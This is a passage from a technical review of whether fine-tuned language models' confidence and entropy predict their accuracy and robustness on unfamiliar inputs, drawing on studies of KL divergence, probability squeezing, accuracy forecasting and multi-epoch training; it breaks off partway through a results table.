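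Errors do accumulate in practice, at least in older models. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this in generated text and compared it with perplexity, which is computed from the average token loss on reference text. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step, but only 0.40 with a measure of accumulated error. Confidence measured on reference answers has the same limitation, because those answers contain none of the model's own mistakes.

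A more recent experiment suggests that training a model on its own text helps it. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* used SFT to teach a model to fix bugs without rewriting the rest of the code, then used that model as a teacher to score text written by a student model. On kinds of bugs absent from training, the teacher scored 0.450 on a measure of needless rewriting and the student scored 0.059. The student also fixed slightly more bugs (80.0% against 77.5%). These results would be expected if SFT's weakness lay in the situations its training data leave out. But the student's entropy also collapsed during training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on its own text from the effect of greater confidence.

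### Rescaling the logits

Changing the temperature alters confidence on every input but leaves every greedy answer the same, so the causal claim fails in its broadest form. Lowering the temperature widens the margin, but it magnifies the effect of any edit by the same factor. In the near-tie of 0.40 against 0.35, a temperature of 0.05 increases the margin from 0.13 to 2.7 and makes the top token 14 times as probable as the runner-up. An edit that used to reduce the margin by 0.2 now reduces it by 4, so it still flips the choice.

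Nobody proposes to fix a brittle model this way, of course. But ordinary training can have a similar effect, as a simplified model in Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, helps to show. In this model the network turns each input $x$ into a fixed list of features $h(x)$, and each token's logit is a weighted sum of those features. If the top two tokens have weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the smallest change in the features that can flip the choice has length

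$$\frac{m}{\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert}$$

Doubling all the weights doubles both the margin and the denominator. The model becomes more confident, but the same edits still flip its choices. Extra training makes greedy answers steadier only if it increases the ratio of the margin to the denominator, and the output distribution alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

The same set-up gives the effect of one SFT step on an input that the step did not use. If the step trains on input $u$ with demonstrated token $y$, the logits on another input $o$ change by

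$$\Delta z(o) = \eta\,\bigl(h(u)\cdot h(o)\bigr)\,(\mathbf{1}_y - p(u))$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p(u)$ is the list of the model's probabilities on the training input, and $\mathbf{1}_y$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.5 and a rival 0.4. The step widens the gap between them on the training input by 0.9 units. If the features of the unfamiliar input overlap only a fifth as much with those of the training input, the gap changes there by 0.18 units, in favour of the same token whether or not it is right.

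On this account, confidence gained in training carries over to inputs that the network represents as similar, and it improves accuracy only where the same answer is correct. Real networks also change their features during training, so the formula is only a guide to their behavior. Ren and Sutherland's general analysis similarly multiplies the model's error on a training example by a measure of that example's similarity to another input. It assumes that the relative influence of training examples on other inputs stays fairly stable.

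### When a flat distribution is correct

Sometimes the right distribution is spread over several answers. Suppose the demonstrations answer a prompt in three ways, with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 1.03 nats, the lowest possible. A model that assigns probability 0.98 to the most common answer and 0.01 to each of the others has an average loss of 2.31 nats, and will hardly ever produce the other two good answers. When only one of several sampled answers has to be right, limited confidence has a provable advantage.

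A distribution should also be flat when the model lacks the facts. With no information about a person's birthday, the model should give each of the 365 days the same probability, which yields an entropy of 5.9 nats. Moving all the probability to one day would make the model overconfident while leaving its chance of being right at 1 in 365. The flat output does signal that the answer is likely to be wrong, consistent with the input-level claim. But correcting the answer requires the missing fact, so more training on data without it won't help. Whether fine-tuned models spread probability this way on unfamiliar questions has to be tested empirically.

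A researcher who records only entropy can't distinguish either case from a model that needs more training. Semantic entropy helps if the options are rewordings of one answer, but not if they are different good answers, such as possible names for a cat.

### Covering every answer or settling on one

SFT and reinforcement learning deal differently with multiple good answers. The usual explanation involves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

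$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence changes value when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL, in which $P$ is the data and $Q$ is the model. Any demonstrated answer to which the model assigns almost no probability adds a very large term, so the model has to cover every demonstrated answer. In the reverse KL, $P$ is the model and $Q$ is the target. An answer that the model never gives contributes nothing, so the model can drop a good answer with little penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for giving answers that are unlikely under the target.

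The difference shows up when a model can't match its target exactly. In this example, the target splits nearly all its probability between two good answers:

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Peaked model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

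The spread-out model is better by forward KL, even though it gives the bad answer 30% of the time. The suspicion of flat models therefore has some basis, because training an imperfect model to cover everything can leave probability on bad answers. If a model could match the target exactly, KL would be zero in both directions and the choice of direction wouldn't matter. Covering the data doesn't imply flat outputs on the training prompts, since fine-tuning sets often give one answer per prompt.

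In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward $r$. Developers may add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$. Lambert shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to this target:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

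Suppose the reference model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. With a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta = 0.2$, the formula multiplies the weight of each right answer by about 148. Their probabilities become 0.74 and 0.25, and the wrong answer drops to 0.01. The ideal result keeps both right answers in their original ratio of three to one.

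Actual training can concentrate probability much further. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a KL penalty, if one answer has the highest reward, the optimal model gives it all the probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a model may also settle on one answer when many are equally right and the penalty is weak. To concentrate on a single answer, the model only has to raise the probability of one token at each position. To keep every right answer in proportion, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers branch, which it may be unable to do. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. If it is correct, a peaked distribution after reinforcement learning may mean only that the model found one answer that works, not that the alternatives are wrong.

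The direction of the KL divergence doesn't settle which method makes models more robust. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that SFT can erode old skills even though its loss favours broad coverage, because it covers only its own dataset and can take probability away from old behaviour to do so, whereas reinforcement learning can shift behaviour on the new task and leave the rest alone. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimising reverse KL only with the KL penalty, which many recent training recipes omit. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* considers the explanation based on KL direction incomplete because reinforcement learning still tends to forget less without the penalty.

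### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland also tracked how fine-tuning redistributes probability among whole answers. They trained six small models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 chat examples at a time. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The demonstrated answers became more likely throughout SFT. Rephrasings of them became more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled words became less likely from the start.

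One explanation is that each update raises the probability of the demonstrated answer and, more weakly, of similar answers, while lowering the probability of all others. The upward effect fades as the model approaches certainty, and the downward effect then outweighs it. Long SFT can therefore make good rewordings less likely, as well as nonsense.

A more worrying result for the causal claim is that, as fine-tuning continued, the probability of a training answer kept rising even on prompts that asked a different question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why fine-tuning can make models hallucinate, for instance by using a phrase from one answer in reply to another question. They measured probabilities rather than how often models made such mistakes, so the link to hallucination is a hypothesis, but the result does show that more training can raise confidence in wrong answers.

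The "squeezing effect" appears when training pushes down an answer's probability. SFT is not designed to do this, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in their simplified model, pushing one token down always makes the most probable of the other tokens more probable, and that in a very peaked distribution all the rest become less probable. The update raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable one's logit rises most.

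Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and one large update (an effective learning rate of 1) lowers the probability of the last. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last token lost only 0.008, but the most likely token gained 0.10, nearly all of it from the middle two, which the update did not target. If all four had started at 0.25, the other three would have gained equally.

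In the DPO experiments, the log-probabilities of the tracked responses fell, including those of the preferred answers, while the log-probability of the sequence formed by the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Such a sequence may not be a good or even coherent answer. This squeezing of probability toward the model's top choices was stronger after longer SFT, which had already made the models' output distributions more peaked before DPO began.

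Ren and Sutherland weakened the effect by including the rejected answers in SFT, which made them less improbable when DPO started. After four epochs of DPO, this version beat the standard one in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The comparisons measured answer quality, not robustness to unfamiliar inputs, but they are evidence against sharpening a model as much as possible before further training.

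Ren (2025) extends this work in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and considers updates that make one answer more likely and another less likely. If both changes apply to the same context, the squeezing effect cancels out in a single step. But the two answers soon diverge, so later tokens have different contexts and the effect can build up. Ren tested this in a toy model with 16 tokens. Training only on sequences to imitate made the model's output distributions flatter, while adding an equal number of sequences to avoid made them more peaked.

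The flattening shows little about ordinary SFT, because Ren drew all the tokens uniformly at random, so a flat distribution was the correct thing to learn. The peaks are more informative, because the model became confident even though the sequences to imitate and the sequences to avoid came from the same uniform distribution, which favoured no token over another.

### What experiments have to measure

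None of these arguments shows how far unfamiliar inputs move a real model's logits compared with its margins. A researcher could find out by making the same edits to the inputs of two checkpoints, one with more SFT than the other, and recording the original margin and the change in it. If the extra SFT widened the margins but the changes stayed the same size, it would make the model's choices steadier. If both grew by the same factor, the model would be more confident, but its choices would be just as easy to change. The test should include edits that change the right answer, since a steadier model could do worse on those.

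For long answers, we need to know how often a model recovers from a mistake. One could measure this directly by inserting a wrong step into a partly written solution and letting each checkpoint continue. A checkpoint with more training might make fewer mistakes of its own but be less likely to recover from one already in the text, and average entropy would not show this.

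## Confidence as a forecast of failure on unfamiliar inputs

Several groups have tested whether trained models' confidence falls where their accuracy does. These studies don't change the models' confidence, so they can't show that raising it would help. They are still relevant to the input-level claim, and some also allow comparisons between models.

### Forecasting accuracy on a whole test set

People who deploy a model usually have plenty of new inputs but few checked answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), a way to estimate accuracy on the new inputs from confidence alone. The user takes familiar questions with known answers and picks a confidence threshold so that the share of questions below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new questions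 below the same threshold is the forecast error rate.

Suppose a model answers ten familiar questions with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45, and gets eight right. Two of the confidences are below a threshold of 0.65, which matches the number of errors. On ten new questions the confidences are 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.67, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.40. Five are below 0.65, so the threshold predicts an accuracy of 50%. Averaging the ten confidences would predict 67%.

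The two familiar questions below the threshold may not be the two the model got wrong, because ATC matches only the counts. ATC also sets a separate threshold for each model. A model with low confidence on every input gets a lower threshold, so ATC predicts a drop in accuracy only when confidence falls below that model's usual level. ATC's successes support the input-level claim as applied to whole test sets, but they don't show that models with flatter outputs are more brittle.

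Garg and colleagues tested ATC on text with DistilBERT, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. ATC's forecasts were off by about 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Using average confidence as the forecast gave errors of 8.0 and 16.8 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 2.4 and 11.0. ATC's error varied more on images, from below 1 point on natural variants of a standard photo collection to about 18 points when familiar categories contained kinds of objects missing from training.

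Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. If the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, the model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy drops. Any forecast from confidence therefore relies on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

Another method uses several fine-tuned models and ignores their confidence. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) builds on the observation that, for many changes of data, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar ones, once both have gone through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$:

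$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{OOD}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{ID}) + b$$

Fitting this line directly would require the right answers to the unfamiliar inputs. But the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer often follows a line with the same slope and intercept, and measuring agreement requires no right answers. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 75%. If we skip the probit step for simplicity, the line through these points has a slope of 1.5 and predicts that a model with 85% accuracy on familiar inputs will have 67.5% accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

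The study fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and related models to answer questions about Wikipedia passages or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The errors it reports are relative to the true score, so an error of 3.6% on a true accuracy of 60% is about 2 percentage points.

| Unfamiliar test set | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on Reddit posts | 3.6% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
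| Questions on Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% | 34.9% |
| Questions on New York Times articles | 1.6% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Questions on new Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| Sentence pairs from new genres (MNLI) | 0.6% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Sentence pairs from another dataset (SNLI) | 2.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |

Confidence was a poor forecast of performance on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, the texts least like Wikipedia. Agreement was much better there, but only with a suitable mix of models. When each copy of a single base model had a different randomly initialised output layer, the forecast error from agreement on Reddit posts was 3.5%. The error rose to 9.6% when the copies differed only in the order of their training data, and to 13.9% when each copy trained on a different sample of the data. Agreement also fails on models without fine-tuning.

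ATC and agreement-on-the-line predate the current generation of models. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested nine newer models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. It summarised the entropy along each answer in up to 17 statistics, trained a small classifier on one to four of the question sets to predict from these statistics whether an answer was correct, and used the classifier to forecast accuracy on the remaining sets. When the classifier was trained on one easy and one very hard set, the average error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. With only one training set, the typical error was 20 to 27 points.

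ATC did well in this comparison. Its typical error was 8 points when it used the highest entropy at any token in the answer and 15 points when it used the average entropy, possibly because one very uncertain step matters more than mild uncertainty throughout.

The classifier was much less useful for single answers. Its ability to forecast accuracy on a question set was almost unrelated to its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, probably because errors on single answers cancel out in the average. A raw measure could also rank wrong answers above right ones more often than not. For GPT-OSS 20B, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.41 on one mathematics set and 0.33 on another, where 0.5 is chance. Average entropy scored 0.77 and 0.74 on the same answers.

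These question sets were new to the classifier, but the models may well have trained on similar problems. The study mainly shows that entropy can distinguish easy tests from hard ones. This result is useful for monitoring a deployed model, but it is weaker evidence about inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

### Confidence and rewording

Predicting what happens to a single question is a harder test for confidence. Zhuo and colleagues found that high confidence went with steady results under rewording for Mistral-7B-Instruct and two sizes of InternLM2-Chat on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. They plotted average confidence at each level of sensitivity to rewording but gave no correlation coefficient, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

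Easy questions may explain much of this pattern, since a model can be confident and right on them regardless of wording. A model's results can also be steady because it fails consistently. In a comparison on programming problems, GPT-4o solved 79.8% on average but was about twice as sensitive to wording as Llama3-70B-Instruct, which solved 70.8%. Llama tended to fail under every wording of problems that were hard for it, whereas GPT-4o often succeeded under some wordings.

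Testing only one wording of a question can also hide a model's uncertainty about the answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9 under one wording and B a probability of 0.9 under another. Each output has an entropy of only 0.33 nats, but averaging the two gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 and sampled six answers to each, either all from one wording or one from each of six paraphrases. Using paraphrases raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting errors from 0.756 to 0.803. The AUROC of a measure based on how far apart the answers were in meaning rose from 0.790 to 0.849. The gains were smaller on Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions, where the AUROC of ordinary entropy stayed close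 to chance, at 0.54 to 0.55, with either sampling method.

Cox and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, drawing 12 answers per question. Spreading the samples over six paraphrases hardly changed the base model's trivia AUROC, from 0.875 to 0.881, but raised the chat model's from 0.792 to 0.836. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. They attribute this to overfitting in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which earlier work had linked to more peaked outputs. But the chat model had also gone through SFT, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effects.

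This result is compatible with that of Zhuo and colleagues, because confident answers can be steadier on average even though confidence measured on one wording misses part of the model's uncertainty. For the input-level claim, this means that a peaked output is weaker evidence that the model will succeed on an input than a flat output is that it will fail, at least when only one wording has been tried.

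### What a model outputs when it lacks the knowledge

A model's output on an unfamiliar question need not be flat. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that the model gives the kind of answer that fine-tuning taught it to give when it lacked the relevant knowledge. If the model can't link a training question to its answer, it can still lower the loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. Its best "blind guess" is to give each answer a probability equal to that answer's frequency among the training examples unfamiliar to it.

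In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of training data from MMLU, whose questions have four options. They counted an example as unfamiliar if the base model, given a few solved examples, assigned a low probability to the right answer. In the first version, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were evenly spread over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both tuned models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four options, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

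A model that guesses evenly among four options has an entropy of 1.39 nats, while one that guesses evenly between two has 0.69. If the right answers are evenly spread over the four options, both models are right a quarter of the time. The model trained on B and C therefore has half the entropy, and so appears more confident, without being more accurate. An entropy threshold that catches blind guesses in one model could miss them in the other.

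With trivia questions, the default for unfamiliar inputs could be a single fixed reply. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with unfamiliar questions labelled "I don't know", gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and its use of the phrase didn't depend on familiarity. The second model's output can therefore become concentrated on one reply because the model lacks the answer, which is the behaviour its trainers wanted.

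In reinforcement learning, the reward similarly determined the model's default response to unfamiliar questions. In one MMLU setup, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong answer lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0. The researchers applied the same idea to long answers by training a reward model to avoid overrating claims it couldn't check. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, and 64% with the cautious one.

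The test questions in the trivia and MMLU experiments came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions. They were unfamiliar because the base model lacked the knowledge to answer them, not because the topic or format was new. In that setting, the results are evidence against the idea that more SFT cures blind guessing. More passes over the same data would reinforce the model's default response without supplying the missing facts.

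### A fine-tuned tagger on unfamiliar text

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the input-level claim more directly in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings to list the people, organisations and places in each sentence. They then tested the model on other filings, financial news and tweets on general topics, without further tuning.

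The study compared several confidence signals, including the length-normalised probability of the whole output, the probability of only the tokens that spell a name, and the share of five sampled outputs that contained the name. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating correct names from mistakes.

| Confidence signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
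| Probability of the name's tokens | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Share of samples containing the name | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The best signal on familiar text was the worst on both kinds of unfamiliar text. This is probably because the model writes its answer in JSON, so most of the output is brackets, quotation marks and fixed labels, which the fine-tuned model predicts with near certainty on any input. The probability of the whole output, averaged per token, stayed above 0.9 on tweets even for wrong answers. The model had mostly learned the format, so this high average was not evidence that it had learned the task well.

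Agreement between samples was better calibrated than the probabilities, but on news and tweets, the names that the model repeated most consistently did not have high accuracy. The model tended to tag prominent capitalised words as people or organisations, and it did so in all five samples.

These differences affect how much a user gains by discarding uncertain outputs. When the model answered only the 40% of filing sentences it was most confident about, the share with an error fell from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, it fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the model answered a small fraction of the sentences. The model made errors on about 95% of the tweets, and no confidence signal could separate out a usefully large group without errors.

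In a larger Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, whole-output probability also fell, from 0.76 on filings to 0.64 on tweets, though Zheng and colleagues trained this model only once. Both models are small and weak at the task, and the three kinds of text differ in more than style. A separate BERT tagger, which labels words instead of generating text, was much more accurate on filings, where its confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC fell to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets, so confidence that detects errors very well on familiar text may still detect them poorly on other text.

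Low confidence on an input does tend to predict an error. Even on tweets, names to which the tagger gave lower probability were more often wrong. But the tendency weakens on unfamiliar text, where people would most want to rely on it, and its strength depends on which tokens they measure. A low-confidence answer is worth checking, and so is a high-confidence answer to an unfamiliar input. *Confident in a Confidence Score* adds a further reason to check, since it found that these signals change unpredictably with SFT.

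### Comparing flatter and more peaked models

Tuning can make a model more confident on unfamiliar inputs without making it much more accurate. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on instruction data in widely used languages and tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

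They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model toward a slightly less certain target than usual. This gives pairs of models with the same base and data but different flatness. The table shows average accuracy and entropy on GlobalMMLU, a set of four-option questions, for models tuned on the OpenHermes dataset. The entropies appear to be in bits, because several exceed 1.39, the maximum for four options in nats.

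| Base model | Before SFT | After SFT | After SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6%, 1.79 | 37.2%, 0.95 | 37.0%, 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4%, 1.86 | 37.2%, 1.56 | 37.4%, 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1%, 1.59 | 43.9%, 1.35 | 43.8%, 1.52 |

Ordinary SFT nearly halved the entropy of Gemma2-2B's outputs and raised its accuracy by 4.6 points, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.32. The smoothed version was just as accurate as the ordinary SFT model, though its outputs were almost as flat as the base model's. Flat outputs are therefore not always a sign of poor learning.

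On MMLU-ProX, a harder set with up to ten options, accuracy gains were larger than the paper's description of "marginal or non-existent" suggests. Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 19.2% to 25.9% while its outputs became slightly flatter, with entropy rising from 0.39 to 0.44, which fits poorly with the model-level claim. These averages combine languages that were and weren't in the tuning data, so they don't isolate how much accuracy drops from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, but they do show that flatness and accuracy can change independently across languages.

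The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026). *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 questions in each of six other languages. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 45.3% to 78.8% on average and GPT-OSS-20B from 58.5% to 80.5%, while the other five models gained at most 2.3 points. Training shifted probability toward the right answers, and the shift was larger where the outputs had been flatter before. In this study, models with flat outputs did badly, and fine-tuning made them both more confident and more accurate on languages outside the training data.

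But the two GPT-OSS models could probably already read the text. The test required them to pick a digit immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and letting them reason first helped about as much as fine-tuning did. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the answer format. The instruction at the start of each prompt was also in Arabic in every test, so part of the input remained familiar. These results suggest that flat outputs can be a sign that a model hasn't yet learned how to answer, which a short round of SFT can fix. They don't show that a model that already knows the format would become more robust if its outputs were more peaked.

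In the agreement-on-the-line experiments, models trained from different base models and for different numbers of epochs lay close to the same line in the question-answering and sentence-pair tests, so accuracy on familiar inputs nearly determined accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The study didn't report flatness, but if models at the same point on the line differed in it, the difference had little effect on robustness. On these tasks, extra training seems to have moved models along the line rather than above it.

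Average confidence is also a poor way to choose between models because a model can be confident for a bad reason. If one model answers "B" to every question with near-certainty and another gives a variety of equally certain answers, their average entropies are the same. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, ranked image classifiers without using labels and found that confidence worked better when combined with a measure of how widely a model spread its predictions over the possible classes. One such combination subtracts the average entropy of single predictions from the entropy of their average:

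$$H\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

For four options, this is 0 for the model that always answers "B" and 1.39 nats for a model that puts all its probability on one option each time but chooses all four equally often. The value still doesn't show whether the varied answers are right.

Comparing confidence is no simpler with newer and larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than the benchmark's random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. The benchmark did not test unfamiliar inputs, and stated confidence can differ from the output distribution, but the results are another reason not to judge a model's reliability by its overall level of confidence.

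The model-level claim has much weaker support than the input-level one. The clearest evidence for it comes from models that had trouble with the answer format, and in the label-smoothing pairs, a model with much flatter output probabilities can be just as accurate across many languages. When choosing between two tuned models that can both follow the format, testing them on a small labelled sample of the unfamiliar inputs would be a better guide than comparing their entropies.

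## What happens when supervised fine-tuning runs longer

The easiest part of the claim to test is whether more training fixes a brittle model, because a researcher only has to train for longer. Four recent studies did so, and their results conflict. In two, accuracy kept rising for around eight epochs or more in all but the smallest models. In the other two, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs peaked after about two to four epochs and then fell. All four bear on the causal claim because they varied the amount of training. But only one measured entropy, so the other three can't show whether added confidence was related to the result.

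### More passes over fewer examples

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on long worked answers (up to 10,000 tokens each) in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. In their main comparison, they fixed the number of updates at 51,200, so runs with more epochs used fewer different examples. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch, which if anything favoured the single-epoch runs.

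The table shows average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures in brackets are token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranks first.

| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
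| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled by 16 epochs and then stayed level. Qwen3-8B's also peaked at 16 epochs, but then declined. Qwen3-4B, which memorised its training answers fastest, peaked at eight epochs and had lost more than half of its best score by 128 epochs.

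These runs are all equally long, so they show the value of repetition rather than of further training. A second experiment in the study trained Olmo3-7B for longer on fixed sets of mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. In this setting, longer training helped. Going from 4 to 16 epochs on the same 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%, and going from 8 to 32 epochs on 800 examples raised it from 25.4% to 30.1%.

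Whether confidence was the reason is less clear. Token accuracy rose up to about 16 epochs, which shows that training changed which tokens the models ranked first and so did much more than sharpen existing preferences. Once token accuracy reaches 100%, further training can't improve the ranking on those examples and can only widen the gap between the top token and the rest. From 32 to 128 epochs, Olmo3-7B gained nothing and both Qwen models got worse. This part of the experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of confidence, and it is evidence against the claim that confidence was the cause. However, the number of different examples also fell from 1,600 to 400, which alone may explain the decline.

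Kopiczko and colleagues also found that as Olmo3-7B's entropy on held-out answers fell, its loss on them rose. This can happen if the model assigns more probability to a token other than the one in the reference answer. For example, a model might give the most likely token a probability of 0.5, the reference token 0.3 and a third token 0.2. If these change to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.25 nats while the loss rises from 1.20 to 3.00. Rising held-out loss is usually considered overfitting, yet benchmark accuracy improved. A good answer can be written in other ways, so a model can assign the reference less probability and still solve more problems.

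### Finished and unfinished answers

Much of the gain came from models finishing more of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, since answers that ran past it counted as wrong. Single-epoch versions of Olmo3-7B finished 24% of their answers, while the 32-epoch versions finished about 89%.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that accuracy among finished answers on GPQA was 43.0% after one epoch, 45.7% after four and 40.6% after 16. Between one and 16 epochs, the share of finished answers rose from 31% to 99%, and overall accuracy rose from 13% to 40%. The entire gain in overall accuracy therefore came from the model finishing more answers.

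The model may still have improved at science. The one-epoch version probably finished the easier questions, and keeping the same accuracy while answering nearly all the questions is harder. The 16-epoch version finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, which is 39% of the additional answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The study gives no such breakdown for AIME, where guessing hardly helps because the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

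A model that can't finish a long answer hasn't learned the format, as with the GPT-OSS models that Haj Ahmed and colleagues tuned, and more SFT is a sensible remedy. But the one-epoch model's unfinished answers may not have come from flat output distributions, because a model stuck in a loop can be very confident. Kopiczko and colleagues measured entropy on reference answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model was uncertain or looping.

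Another result in the study suggests that the models were learning how to lay out an answer. Olmo3-7B learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA when trained on wrong solutions, and 37.3% and 23.4% when trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder, more instructive problems, and that repetition brings out abilities the base model already had. They didn't test either idea, and they call explaining the benefit of repetition an open problem.

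Training repeatedly on 200 examples reduced the model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, less than a single pass over a larger dataset did with the same number of updates.

### An early dip followed by recovery

Kopiczko and colleagues trained each configuration separately, so their results don't show what happens during a single run. Ren and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B-Base repeatedly as it trained for eight epochs on long solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and an automatic checker confirmed the final answers. The table gives averages over three runs.

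| Test | Base model | ¼ epoch | 1 epoch | 8 epochs |
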